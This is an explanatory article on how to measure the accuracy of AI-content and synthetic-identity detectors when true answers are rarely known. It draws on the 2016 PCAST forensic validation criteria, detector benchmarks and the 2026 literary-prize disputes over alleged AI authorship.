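# Measuring the accuracy of AI-content and synthetic-identity detectors when true answers are rarely known

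## The quantities to be measured and why true answers are scarce

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine produced a text, image, recording or video. Synthetic-identity detectors help banks, lenders and public agencies estimate whether the person named in an application exists. A synthetic identity is an invented person whom a fraudster puts together from real and false personal data, sometimes adding an AI-generated face or persona. Teachers, editors, prize juries and fraud departments act on the output of these programs, so it matters how often the programs err. The usual way to find an error rate is to compare verdicts with the ground truth, which is what each item really is (human-made or AI-generated, a real person or an invented one). Error rates are hard to measure in ordinary use because almost nobody learns the ground truth.

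### Scores, thresholds and flags

Text detectors have two broad designs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used one of each on a sample of 5.1 million web pages. Open Pangram is a classifier, built by further training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on labelled examples. Binoculars needs no such training. It measures how surprising a text is to one language model and divides that by how surprising a sibling model's own predictions would be, on the theory that machine text is closer to what a model expects. Detectors of images, audio and video are also mostly classifiers, and they pick up traces of the generating software, such as regularities in the pixels or an odd spectrum in a cloned voice. Synthetic-identity detectors mainly check records to see whether a name, a date of birth, an address and an identity number have a plausible history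 together, and some also check the applicant's photograph.

In each case, the detector usually outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that the item looks more synthetic. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Medical writers more often quote specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.

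Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, or at best leaves one of them unchanged. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the threshold, and the best threshold varies with the material. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four text detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. For each detector and genre, they looked for the threshold with the widest gap between sensitivity and false positive rate. For Pangram, a commercial detector, that threshold was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0000 on extracts from novels. Some of this spread probably means little, since many thresholds do equally well when the scores of human and AI passages hardly overlap. But it is a good reason not to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text. Jabarian and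 Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they used to measure the errors, which, as they note, lets each detector perform at its best. A user who has to fix the threshold beforehand should expect somewhat worse results.

Researchers who want to avoid choosing a threshold often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic item above a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarizes ranking fairly well but is a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on the flags. For example, a detector could score 2% of genuine items above every synthetic item and the other 98% below every synthetic item. Its AUC would be 0.98, but it could not catch any synthetic items without also flagging that 2% of genuine ones. Another detector could score 98% of synthetic items above every genuine item and the other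 2% below every genuine item. Its AUC would also be 0.98, but with a suitable threshold it could catch 98% of synthetic items without flagging any genuine ones.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure, the share of all tested items that the detector labels correctly. This figure combines the two error rates in proportions that depend on the mix of genuine and synthetic items in the test set. Suppose three detectors are each 95% accurate on a test that is half genuine and half synthetic. The first has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, the second 99% and 9%, and the third 90% and zero. The third may be safe to use on job applicants or students, but the second would wrongly accuse nearly one honest person in eleven.

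Accuracy is almost uninformative when synthetic items are rare. If 1 application in 200 is synthetic, a program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate.

Measured accuracy also depends on the kind of item tested. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, a company that had sold an AI text detector as "98 percent" accurate. The agency's complaint alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is barely better than chance if the test was evenly split. The FTC's order, later made final, bars Workado from making claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time.

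What a person looking at a flag wants to know is a different quantity, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged items that really are synthetic. To work it out one needs the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the prevalence, which is the share of synthetic items in the population that the detector examines. With p for prevalence, the formula is

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

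Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 are synthetic. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 450 of the synthetic applications and 995 of the 99,500 genuine ones. Although the false positive rate is low, only 31% of the 1,445 flagged applications are synthetic.

| Synthetic applications per 100,000 | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
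|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

Sensitivity is 90% in every row. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value raises the share of flags that are correct from 31% to 82%, while raising sensitivity to 100% would raise that share only from 31% to 33%. At low prevalence, whether a flag is worth acting on therefore depends mostly on the false positive rate, and even differences small enough to require thousands of known genuine items to measure can matter.

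Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a cap on false positives and then compare detectors by how much they still catch under it. They call a cap of 0.5% stringent, and Pangram was the only one of the four detectors they tested that met it without losing much sensitivity. At the lender, even a detector exactly at that cap and with 90% sensitivity would be wrong about slightly more than half of the people it flagged. For a teacher whose class hands in AI-written essays a fifth of the time, far more of the same detector's flags would be correct. The positive predictive value therefore differs between users, and a user who does not know the local prevalence cannot compute it.

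### Why confirmation is rare

A lender could settle all this by counting if it knew which of the 1,445 flagged applicants were real. A literary dispute in the autumn of 2026 illustrates how hard it is to find the true answer even for one item, with a willing author and a month to investigate.

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a short story, "The Blue Fighter". Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that the story seemed to be the work of AI. Mutsaka (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story*, that the AI detector Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. According to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), Vara relied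 on Pangram's internal research to claim that its assessments are rarely wrong, and the chair of the prize, Ellah Wakatama, objected that the magazine had published without any human investigation.

The Caine Prize then held an inquiry. Its organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts. According to the result on the prize's *Press* page, dated 11 November 2026, the four Word documents showed up to 27 hours of writing and editing in total, from April to June 2025. The inquiry found no evidence that the author had used generative AI, and the award stands.

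*The Atlantic* did not concede the point. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), broadcast in December, it answered that the same detector had rated all 25 previous winners as fully human, and that raising the possibility that the analysis was correct was in the public interest. The comparison is some evidence that the detector rarely flags human work, but it is weaker than it may seem. Even if all 25 stories were human work, 25 correct verdicts are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 11%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. And no one can be sure that the winning stories from the years after ChatGPT came out were human work.

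How much the flag should change a reader's mind depends on the detector's false positive rate for contemporary literary fiction from Zimbabwe. Assume, for illustration, that one prizewinning story in a hundred is AI-written and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that a flagged story is AI-written is about 90%. With a rate of 1%, it is 48%. The nearest genre to this fiction in Jabarian and Imas's test is English novels from before 2000.

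The draft history suggests that the author wrote "The Blue Fighter" unaided, and for most purposes the author is entitled to the benefit of that evidence. It is weaker as a measurement, because someone who retyped and reworked machine text would also leave a record of many hours of editing, and nobody has measured how often that happens. A person tallying Pangram's errors therefore could not classify the case. It is a false positive according to the prize's finding, but the magazine has not ruled out that it is a true positive.

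Disputes over other prizes in 2026 ended in the same way. Several winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations, and *Granta*, the literary magazine that published the stories, in effect used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as another detector on one of them. Claude classified the story as almost certainly not the unaided work of a human. The magazine's publisher, Rausing, said "we don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know", according to a report from *The Independent* carried by Newswav. The Commonwealth Foundation later reviewed the allegations against the overall winner, Jamir Nazir, and found them baseless. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt investigated the novelist Thélyson Orélien and dropped his book from their longlist, although he too denied using AI. Each institution used its own procedure and standard of proof, so scoring detectors against these decisions would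 measure agreement with the institutions rather than accuracy.

An author's denial carries little information, because innocent and guilty authors have the same reason to deny using AI. Denials may have been more informative a few years ago. Longreads (2026), summarising an earlier article by Vara, notes that authors under suspicion used to admit to using a chatbot and no longer do. Some admissions still happen, such as Philippe Jaenada telling French radio the day after he won the Goncourt that he had used AI in the novel (Euronews, *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel*, 2026). But people who volunteer this are hardly typical of those who use AI and keep quiet, so a collection of admissions would make an unrepresentative test set.

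Jaenada's case also raises the question of what counts as AI-generated. A novelist may use a language model to write a paragraph, polish a draft, or only fix the grammar. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI-generated if a language model wrote or revised the text. A school might reasonably allow a model to revise text but not to write it. Until a detector's user chooses a rule, some of the detector's verdicts are neither right nor wrong.

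When a thief opens an account in a real person's name, that person eventually gets a bill and complains. A synthetic identity has no such person to report the fraud, so the lender may miss it or record the loss as ordinary bad debt. The complaints come instead from genuine applicants whom the detector wrongly flagged, and only from those willing to argue. The rest apply elsewhere and remain in the lender's files as suspected fraud.

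Provenance marks can supply true answers for only some items. Some generators embed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their output, and some cameras and editing programs attach signed records of a file's origin. Such a mark can confirm that an item is synthetic, but a missing mark does not show whether it is, because many generators add none and a screenshot, a paraphrase or an upload to a social network can destroy one.

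The remaining difficulty is that people investigate what already looks suspicious. No one examined the metadata of the 25 earlier Caine winners. NPR raises the related question of who decides which texts to check, since many of the writers accused in 2026 were Black. This selection distorts accuracy estimates even when every investigation is perfect. Suppose the lender thoroughly investigates all 1,445 flagged applications and files the others as genuine. It finds 450 synthetic identities, all of them flagged, and concludes that its detector has a sensitivity of 100%. The true figure is 90%, because the detector missed another 50 that are now on file as good customers. The estimated false positive rate is almost right, at 1%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when the chance of learning an item's ground truth depends on the detector's verdict.

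The problem also arises when journalists run whole archives through a detector. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 human-written stories on average, and journalists report that flag but not the 999 correct verdicts.

### Three unknowns and one number

Without ground truth, an operator is left with the share of items that the detector flags. It relates to the other quantities by a short equation:

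share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The equation has one known number on the left and three unknowns on the right, so many combinations of values fit the lender's 1,445 flags in 100,000 applications. The example assumed 500 synthetic applications, but the same count would result from no synthetic applications and a false positive rate of 1.445%. It would also result from about 1,600 synthetic applications if the detector caught 90% of them and never flagged a genuine one, or from about 2,700 if it caught only half of them and had a false positive rate of 0.1%. With ten million more applications, the lender would know the share flagged very precisely, but this would not help to choose among these possibilities.

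The equation does set an upper limit on the false positive rate. The share of items flagged is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so for any detector better than chance, the false positive rate cannot exceed the share flagged. A lender that uses such a detector and sees 1.445% of applications flagged knows that the false positive rate on its own applicants is at most 1.445%. This limit is useful when very few items are synthetic, but too loose to be useful when a fifth or a quarter of them are.

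Published counts of AI content often stop at the share flagged. Visokay and colleagues make this complaint about a Pew Research Center study of English-language web pages, which reported the share that a single detector flagged and so inherited that detector's errors. In their own sample the raw share of pages flagged by Open Pangram was well above their corrected estimate even in the years before commercial language models, when there was next to nothing to find. (Their correction draws on those early pages, and part of the gap comes from the make-up of the sample.)

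They also found that error rates vary within one population. Open Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English. NPR cites a 2023 study by a Stanford researcher in which many detectors misclassified the writing of non-native English speakers, though most studies of Pangram, which came later, have found no such false positives. An operator whose items come from several groups has three unknowns for each group (sensitivity, false positive rate and prevalence) but only one observed number, the share flagged.

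## The PCAST standard for showing that a method works

An operator who wants to measure those unknowns needs to run the detector on items of known origin and count its mistakes. Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether their own methods need this kind of test, and they face a similar problem. When a fingerprint examiner tells a court that a print from a crime scene is the defendant's, the court acts on that opinion, and hardly anyone ever learns for certain whether it was right.

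In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised Barack Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, which set out what it would take to show that feature-comparison methods work. In these methods, an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source, such as a suspect's finger or gun, and decides from their similarities whether the first came from the second. They include DNA analysis and the comparison of fingerprints, bullets, bitemarks, shoeprints, hair and handwriting. By 2016 DNA testing of old cases had exonerated 342 convicted people. In roughly half of those cases, prosecutors had relied partly on methods that nobody had seriously tested or on invalid claims of accuracy.

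### Valid in principle and valid in the case at hand

The PCAST standard has two parts. The first, foundational validity, requires studies showing that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who analyses samples from the same sources again gets the same result with a known probability. It is reproducible if different examiners get the same result from the same samples, also with a known probability. It is accurate if examiners get the right answer with known probabilities, both when the samples share a source and when they do not. A method that makes mistakes can still qualify if studies have measured how often it does so and the rate is acceptable for the intended use.

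Validity as applied concerns a single case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, must have used it properly in the case, and must report the false positive rate and sensitivity from the foundational studies. The examiner must also show that the samples in those studies resemble the evidence in the case, so someone who has matched a smeared, partial fingerprint cannot cite an error rate from a study of clean ones.

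PCAST also distinguished objective methods from subjective ones. An objective method has steps so well defined that a machine, or a person exercising little judgment, can carry them out. PCAST preferred objective methods because human judgment introduces bias and varies between examiners. For a subjective method, it would accept only black-box studies as proof of foundational validity. In a black-box study, researchers give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the errors, without looking at how the examiners decide. PCAST held that training and experience could not replace such a study, because examiners rarely find out which of their past verdicts were wrong and so cannot learn from them.

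### The six criteria

PCAST listed six conditions for a validation study:

1. The study has many examiners and a large stock of known samples, of the same quality as real evidence and from the populations that real cases involve.
2. The examiners, and the people they deal with during the study, know nothing about the correct answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis beforehand and do not alter them in the light of the results.
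4. Whoever runs or oversees the study has no stake in how it comes out.
5. Other scientists can obtain the data, the software and the results.
6. Separate groups carry out more than one study and reach similar conclusions.

Several of PCAST's criteria come from drug trials. A company may pay for a drug trial, but independent physicians usually conduct it, and regulators want the analysis plan settled in advance. PCAST excluded inconclusive answers when it computed error rates.

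### One error in 11 million

Courts had been told of much lower error rates than any black-box study has found. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had "an error rate of one per every 11 million cases". The witness had divided the one known mistake in 11 years by the 11 million identifications made in that time. PCAST pointed out that this calculation is valid only if every mistake had been discovered.

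The witness had actually computed the true rate of wrong identifications multiplied by the chance that a wrong identification is discovered. If one identification in 1,000 was wrong, the FBI made 11,000 wrong identifications, and a single known mistake would mean that only about one in 11,000 of them was discovered. Discovery can depend on luck. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. Spanish authorities, who had the same print, could not confirm the match, but few fingerprints are checked by another country's police.

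The figure also has the wrong denominator. A false positive rate is the share of comparisons between prints from different people that are wrongly declared matches, but the 11 million were all comparisons that had ended in a match. A company that divides customer complaints by the number of texts its detector has scanned makes the first mistake, counting only reported errors. If it divides by the number of texts flagged, it makes both mistakes.

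Casework can yield an error figure when a better test is later applied to the same evidence. In 2002 two FBI scientists, Houck and Budowle, reported DNA tests on hairs that examiners had judged indistinguishable in real cases, and 11% of the pairs came from different people. PCAST (2017), in an addendum to its report, called this a stunningly high error rate. The 11% is the share of matches that were wrong, or 1 minus the positive predictive value, so it depends on how often the suspects in those cases were the source of the hair. The false positive rate could be higher or lower.

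### How many tests a low error rate needs

A study with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the results. For a study without errors the bound follows from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is q, the chance of seeing no error in n independent tests is (1 − q)^n. The bound is the q at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives

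upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no errors in 100 tests, the bound is 3.0%, and with no errors in 10 tests, it is 26%. The same formula gives the 11% limit for the 25 earlier Caine Prize winners. For more than about 30 tests, 3 divided by the number of tests is close enough. If there are some errors, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer falls to 5%.

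The formula also gives the size of test needed. To support a claim that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.5%, the stringent cap that Jabarian and Imas proposed, a tester needs 598 genuine items with no false flags. For 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Each false flag increases the number of items needed.

PCAST deliberately takes the cautious option of quoting only the upper bound, because it considers underestimating false positives the serious mistake. The blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law objected that a two-sided interval is just as consistent with a lower error rate. For example, the largest fingerprint study had 6 errors in 3,628 tests, or 0.17%, with an upper bound of 0.33%, but the true rate could also be about 0.06%. PCAST's choice seems right for anyone deciding whether to accuse a person based on a flag, but someone estimating how much AI text is on the web would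 want both ends of the interval.

### Verdicts on fingerprints and firearms

PCAST found two properly designed black-box studies of fingerprint examiners. In the first, which FBI scientists and collaborators published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers made the non-matching pairs hard by searching a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The Miami-Dade police laboratory in Florida ran the second study without such a search, so its non-matching pairs should have been easier. But its examiners made false matches about 25 times as often. The laboratory's researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 false matches were clerical errors, but PCAST did not accept excluding errors after the fact.

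Researchers had mostly tested firearms examiners by giving them a set of bullets or cartridge cases and a set of test shots from a few guns, and asking them to match the two sets. In a closed-set design, the right gun is always among the choices, so an examiner can get a perfect score by picking the nearest match. The head of a US military forensic laboratory compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the first answers help with the rest. The military laboratory then helped pay for an open test by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, in which 218 examiners each made 15 separate comparisons and the right gun was often not among the choices.

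| Study | False matches among conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade, without suspected clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% (1 in 73) |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | 2 of 10,207 | 0.02% | 0.06% (1 in 1,612) |
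| Firearms, Miami-Dade, partly open set | 4 of 192 | 2.1% | 4.7% (1 in 21) |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

Changing the design of the test raised the measured error rate for firearms analysis by a factor of 75 to 100. The studies also used different examiners and guns, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis is foundationally valid, but that its false positive rate is higher than jurors would expect. Firearms analysis fell short because it had only one good study, which is not enough to show that a result is reproducible. PCAST found no adequate studies to support comparing bitemarks, matching a shoeprint to a particular shoe, or comparing hair under a microscope.

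The Ames bound of 2.2% is probably too low, because the formula treats every comparison as independent, but five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. Errors can cluster in the same way when testing a detector, for example if a thousand essays come from fifty students and the program misjudges the style of two of them.

### The objections and PCAST's reply

The FBI published its *Comments on President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Report* on the day the report came out. It complained that PCAST had invented its criteria without showing that scientists accept them, had not said how many black-box studies are enough, and had left out published studies that seemed to qualify. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) accused PCAST of bias because its co-chair Eric Lander sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to free the wrongly convicted,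 and its working group included no forensic scientist. The association also argued that US evidence law admits "technical" and "specialized" knowledge as well as science, and that the Supreme Court's 1999 *Kumho Tire* ruling does not require the first two kinds to be scientifically valid.

The legal argument may be correct, but it concerns what a judge may admit, not how often examiners err. The prosecutors' stronger point was that PCAST had not held the fingerprint studies to its own standard. Under the fourth criterion, people with no stake in the outcome should run the studies, but the FBI ran one and a police laboratory ran the other. PCAST acknowledged this about the FBI's study. The two error rates were also far apart, although the standard requires studies to reach similar conclusions. The firearms study, which fell short only because there was no second study, came from an independent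 laboratory and had a lower upper bound on its error rate than the Miami-Dade fingerprint study. Whether a method passes therefore depends a good deal on how strictly one reads the criteria, and the measured error rates are more useful than the verdicts.

Firearms examiners, who had given PCAST a list of more than 40 studies, defended their literature. Bowers (2016), in *Gun crime labs micro-critique of the PCAST report*, quotes their professional association as saying that its members did most of the research because the field has few profitable uses and private firms take no interest. In its *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References*, the OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee, part of a federal standards body, disputed PCAST's reading of the set-based studies. It argued that these designs reflect real work, since examiners often begin by sorting everything found at a scene.

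PCAST replied in January 2017, after collecting 26 written responses that cited more than 400 papers. On the sorting argument, it said that examiners testify about whether a bullet came from one specific gun, which a sorting exercise does not test, and that closed-set results were very different from open-set ones. The Department of Justice had told PCAST in late December that it had no further studies to add. Many respondents had suggested that a method could be validated without black-box tests, but none had named another way. PCAST granted that judgment, training and studies of how much features vary are valuable, but maintained that only testing can show how accurate a method is.

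In a statement of January 13, 2021, the Department of Justice again criticized the PCAST report. It denied PCAST's claim that feature comparison belongs to measurement science, and it denied that error rates can come only from black-box studies that meet all of PCAST's conditions. By then several courts had relied on the report to limit what firearms examiners could say. Scientists and advocacy groups called on the department to retract the statement, according to the Innocence Project's *Scientists Join the Call to Retract Flawed Department of Justice Statement* (2021).

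People who use a test need to know its error rate whether or not its field counts as measurement science, as anyone buying a pregnancy test does. The Department of Justice had a stronger argument when it said that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. PCAST largely conceded this in its reply, which says that a study establishes a method's reliability only within the range of problems it tested. Outside that range, the department would accept other kinds of evidence of reliability, while PCAST would have the expert admit that the method's reliability is unknown.

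### What carries over to AI detectors

An AI-content detector tests whether an item belongs to a broad class, machine-made content, whereas the methods PCAST judged compare an item with a sample from a suspect. PCAST's verdicts therefore do not apply directly to detectors, but its reasoning about error rates does not depend on this difference.

Automated detectors have only some of the features that PCAST expected of an objective method, the kind it preferred. A fixed version of a program will normally give the same text the same score, whoever runs it and whatever that person suspects. But PCAST also expected the method's steps to be precisely defined, so that scientists could check each one. Outsiders cannot do this when a vendor keeps its model secret. They can only check the program's answers, as they would test a human examiner. Publishing the model's weights would help less than one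 might expect, because no one can inspect millions or billions of numbers as they would a written rule. Vendors can also replace the model without notice, so earlier tests may describe a product that is no longer available.

The closest case PCAST examined is software that interprets DNA mixtures, which are samples containing several people's DNA. PCAST considered the programs a major improvement on human interpretation but noted that their developers had done most of the testing. It accepted the evidence only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In a New York murder case, two leading programs had reached different conclusions about a trace of DNA, perhaps 1% of the sample, and the judge excluded the evidence because testing was insufficient. Mark Perlin, who developed one of the programs, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary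 because it was mathematically impossible for the software's approach to implicate an innocent person. PCAST was not persuaded, because the mathematics depends on assumptions about DNA profiles that could be wrong.

A detector also needs a stated range, such as unedited English essays of more than 300 words from particular language models. In its complaint against Workado, the FTC in effect accused the company of selling a detector for use outside its range. A detector's range, unlike a DNA program's, shrinks over time as new generators appear and people learn to disguise generated content.

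Measured against the six criteria, published evaluations of detectors have a mixed record.

Detector tests usually meet PCAST's requirement for enough samples but struggle to make them representative. Test items cost little, and a detector with no false flags on the 1,992 human passages that Jabarian and Imas used would have an upper bound of 0.15% on its false-positive rate. With 300 passages, the bound would be 1%, and it would cover only one genre if they all came from that genre. Passages from before 2020 may also differ from what people write now. Testers often use a model's output unedited, while a student or a fraudster will edit it. A test whose synthetic items all come from generators that the developer trained on resembles the closed-set firearms study, and its results probably overstate the detector's accuracy in the same way.

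Software cannot pick up hints from the person running the test, but a detector can still fail the second criterion because of its training. If the developer trained it on the test items or near copies of them, it has in effect been given the answers. An outsider usually cannot rule this out when the test uses public benchmarks or old web pages.

Researchers often fail to meet the third requirement because they choose the threshold after seeing the scores, as Jabarian and Imas openly did. To meet it, the tester only has to write down the version, the threshold, the minimum length and the treatment of "mixed" verdicts before running anything.

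Vendors' own figures fail PCAST's fourth criterion, that studies be conducted or overseen by people with no stake in the outcome. PCAST did not object to developers testing their own products, as long as others tested them too. Academic evaluations generally meet the criterion unless the vendor pays for them or selects the texts. Firearms examiners struggled to interest outsiders in doing the research, whereas detectors attract plenty of commercial interest, much of it from companies that sell them.

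Open detectors such as Binoculars can meet the fifth criterion, but commercial ones can't because their software isn't public, even when researchers release their data. Releasing the data also lets the developer train the next version on it. PCAST wanted examiners' test problems made public after each test. Doing the same for detectors would require new items every time.

The sixth requirement may be the hardest to meet. Several groups have tested the best-known detectors, but on different versions, texts and thresholds, so when their results disagree it is hard to tell whether anyone made a mistake. It would be fairly modest to ask for two studies of the same version at the same threshold, by groups unconnected to the vendor. The sixth requirement is also the one that firearms analysis failed to meet.

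Detectors also lack the check that a second fingerprint examiner can provide. Five of the six false matches in the FBI's fingerprint study came on pairs that most examiners had judged correctly, so a second examiner would probably have caught them. The Justice Department suggested multiplying two examiners' error rates, but PCAST rejected this because a hard pair may fool both. Running the same detector twice won't catch its errors, and a writer whose style triggers one false flag may well trigger another on the next essay.

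### Detector output in court

A school or a prize jury can act on a flag without meeting any of these conditions, but US federal courts have rules for admitting evidence. If an expert witness presents a detector's result, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. PCAST defined its two kinds of validity to match these two requirements but left decisions on admissibility to judges. A party can also offer a program's output without an expert to answer questions about it, and Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party authenticate that output by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts that the rules committee's reporter considered abolishing that rule in October 2025 but warned of side effects for simple machine records.

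Proposed Rule 707 would have closed the gap by requiring judges to apply the Rule 702 standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, such as a detector's result on a disputed recording, if the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 when given by a witness. The text, which the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, exempts basic scientific instruments. A party relying on a secret commercial program would have had to show the judge evidence that it was reliable, and PCAST's criteria would have been an obvious guide to what was missing.

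The drafters treated fakes as a separate matter. In its May 2025 papers, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) expected to wait and see whether deepfake audio and video required a new rule, because the existing rules might be flexible enough. A higher committee approved Rule 707 for public comment in June 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, objected that the phrase "machine-generated", taken literally, covers any computer printout (WLF, 2026).

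In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the higher committee sent the rule back for further study together with the deepfake question, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The next step was a small conference with technical experts, which LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) listed for October 15, 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

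## Testing detectors on samples with known answers

For AI detectors, the equivalent of PCAST's black-box study is a benchmark, a set of items of known origin that testers run through one or more detectors. Benchmarks are cheap to make, and many exist. It is harder to work out how far their results apply to the material that a school, journal or newsroom handles.

### Building a benchmark

Testers usually make sure a text is human-written by choosing one from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because few people published machine-written prose before then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 and took its human-written blog posts and short stories from copies the Internet Archive had saved before 2022. An archived copy is safer than the author's own website because authors sometimes rewrite old posts. Nakajima and Mizuno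 (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018.

The synthetic items need more care, because they should differ from the human ones only in their origin. Otherwise a detector can score well by responding to something irrelevant. Epoch AI removed titles and headings for this reason. One model, GPT-5.5, wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its long passages at the end of a sentence. This left only GPT-5.5's passages stopping in mid-thought, so Epoch AI removed the last sentences of other passages too. Nakajima and Mizuno noticed that their human abstracts came with straight quotation marks and plain dashes, while language models produce curved quotation marks and long dashes. They converted everything to the plain forms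 before training their detectors. The conversion changed 46% of the machine texts and 17% of the human ones.

The corpus that Jabarian and Imas used probably still contains a clue of this kind. They asked four language models to write a passage matching each human one in topic and length. But 1,000 of their 1,992 human passages are extracts from old novels, and some of these contain no full stops. On a standard readability formula, the human extracts score at school grade 45 and the machine versions at about grade 10. A detector could identify some of these passages just by checking for full stops.

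People often make a fake video by altering a real one and saving it again, which changes the compression of the whole file even if the alteration is tiny. A detector could then learn to recognise the second save instead of the alteration. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) describes this risk.

The tester also has to choose a threshold. Epoch AI used each product's verdict at its default setting, which is what most customers see. Nakajima and Mizuno set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 30,925 human abstracts, then measured errors on other abstracts. Jabarian and Imas fitted thresholds to each genre. With those thresholds, the commercial detector Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of the passages from any model in any genre, but with a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, it missed 37% of the passages that Claude Opus 4 wrote.

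### False flags on human writing

Epoch AI collected 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known authors, a third of them bloggers, a third fiction writers and a third scientists. It showed each author's five passages to three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. It then reduced the new piece's topic to a plain request, such as a short story about a lost dog, and had the same model write from that request alone. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages. Epoch AI counted a detector's verdict of "mixed" as a miss.

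| Epoch AI's test, June 2026 | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| – fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| – blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
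| – scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

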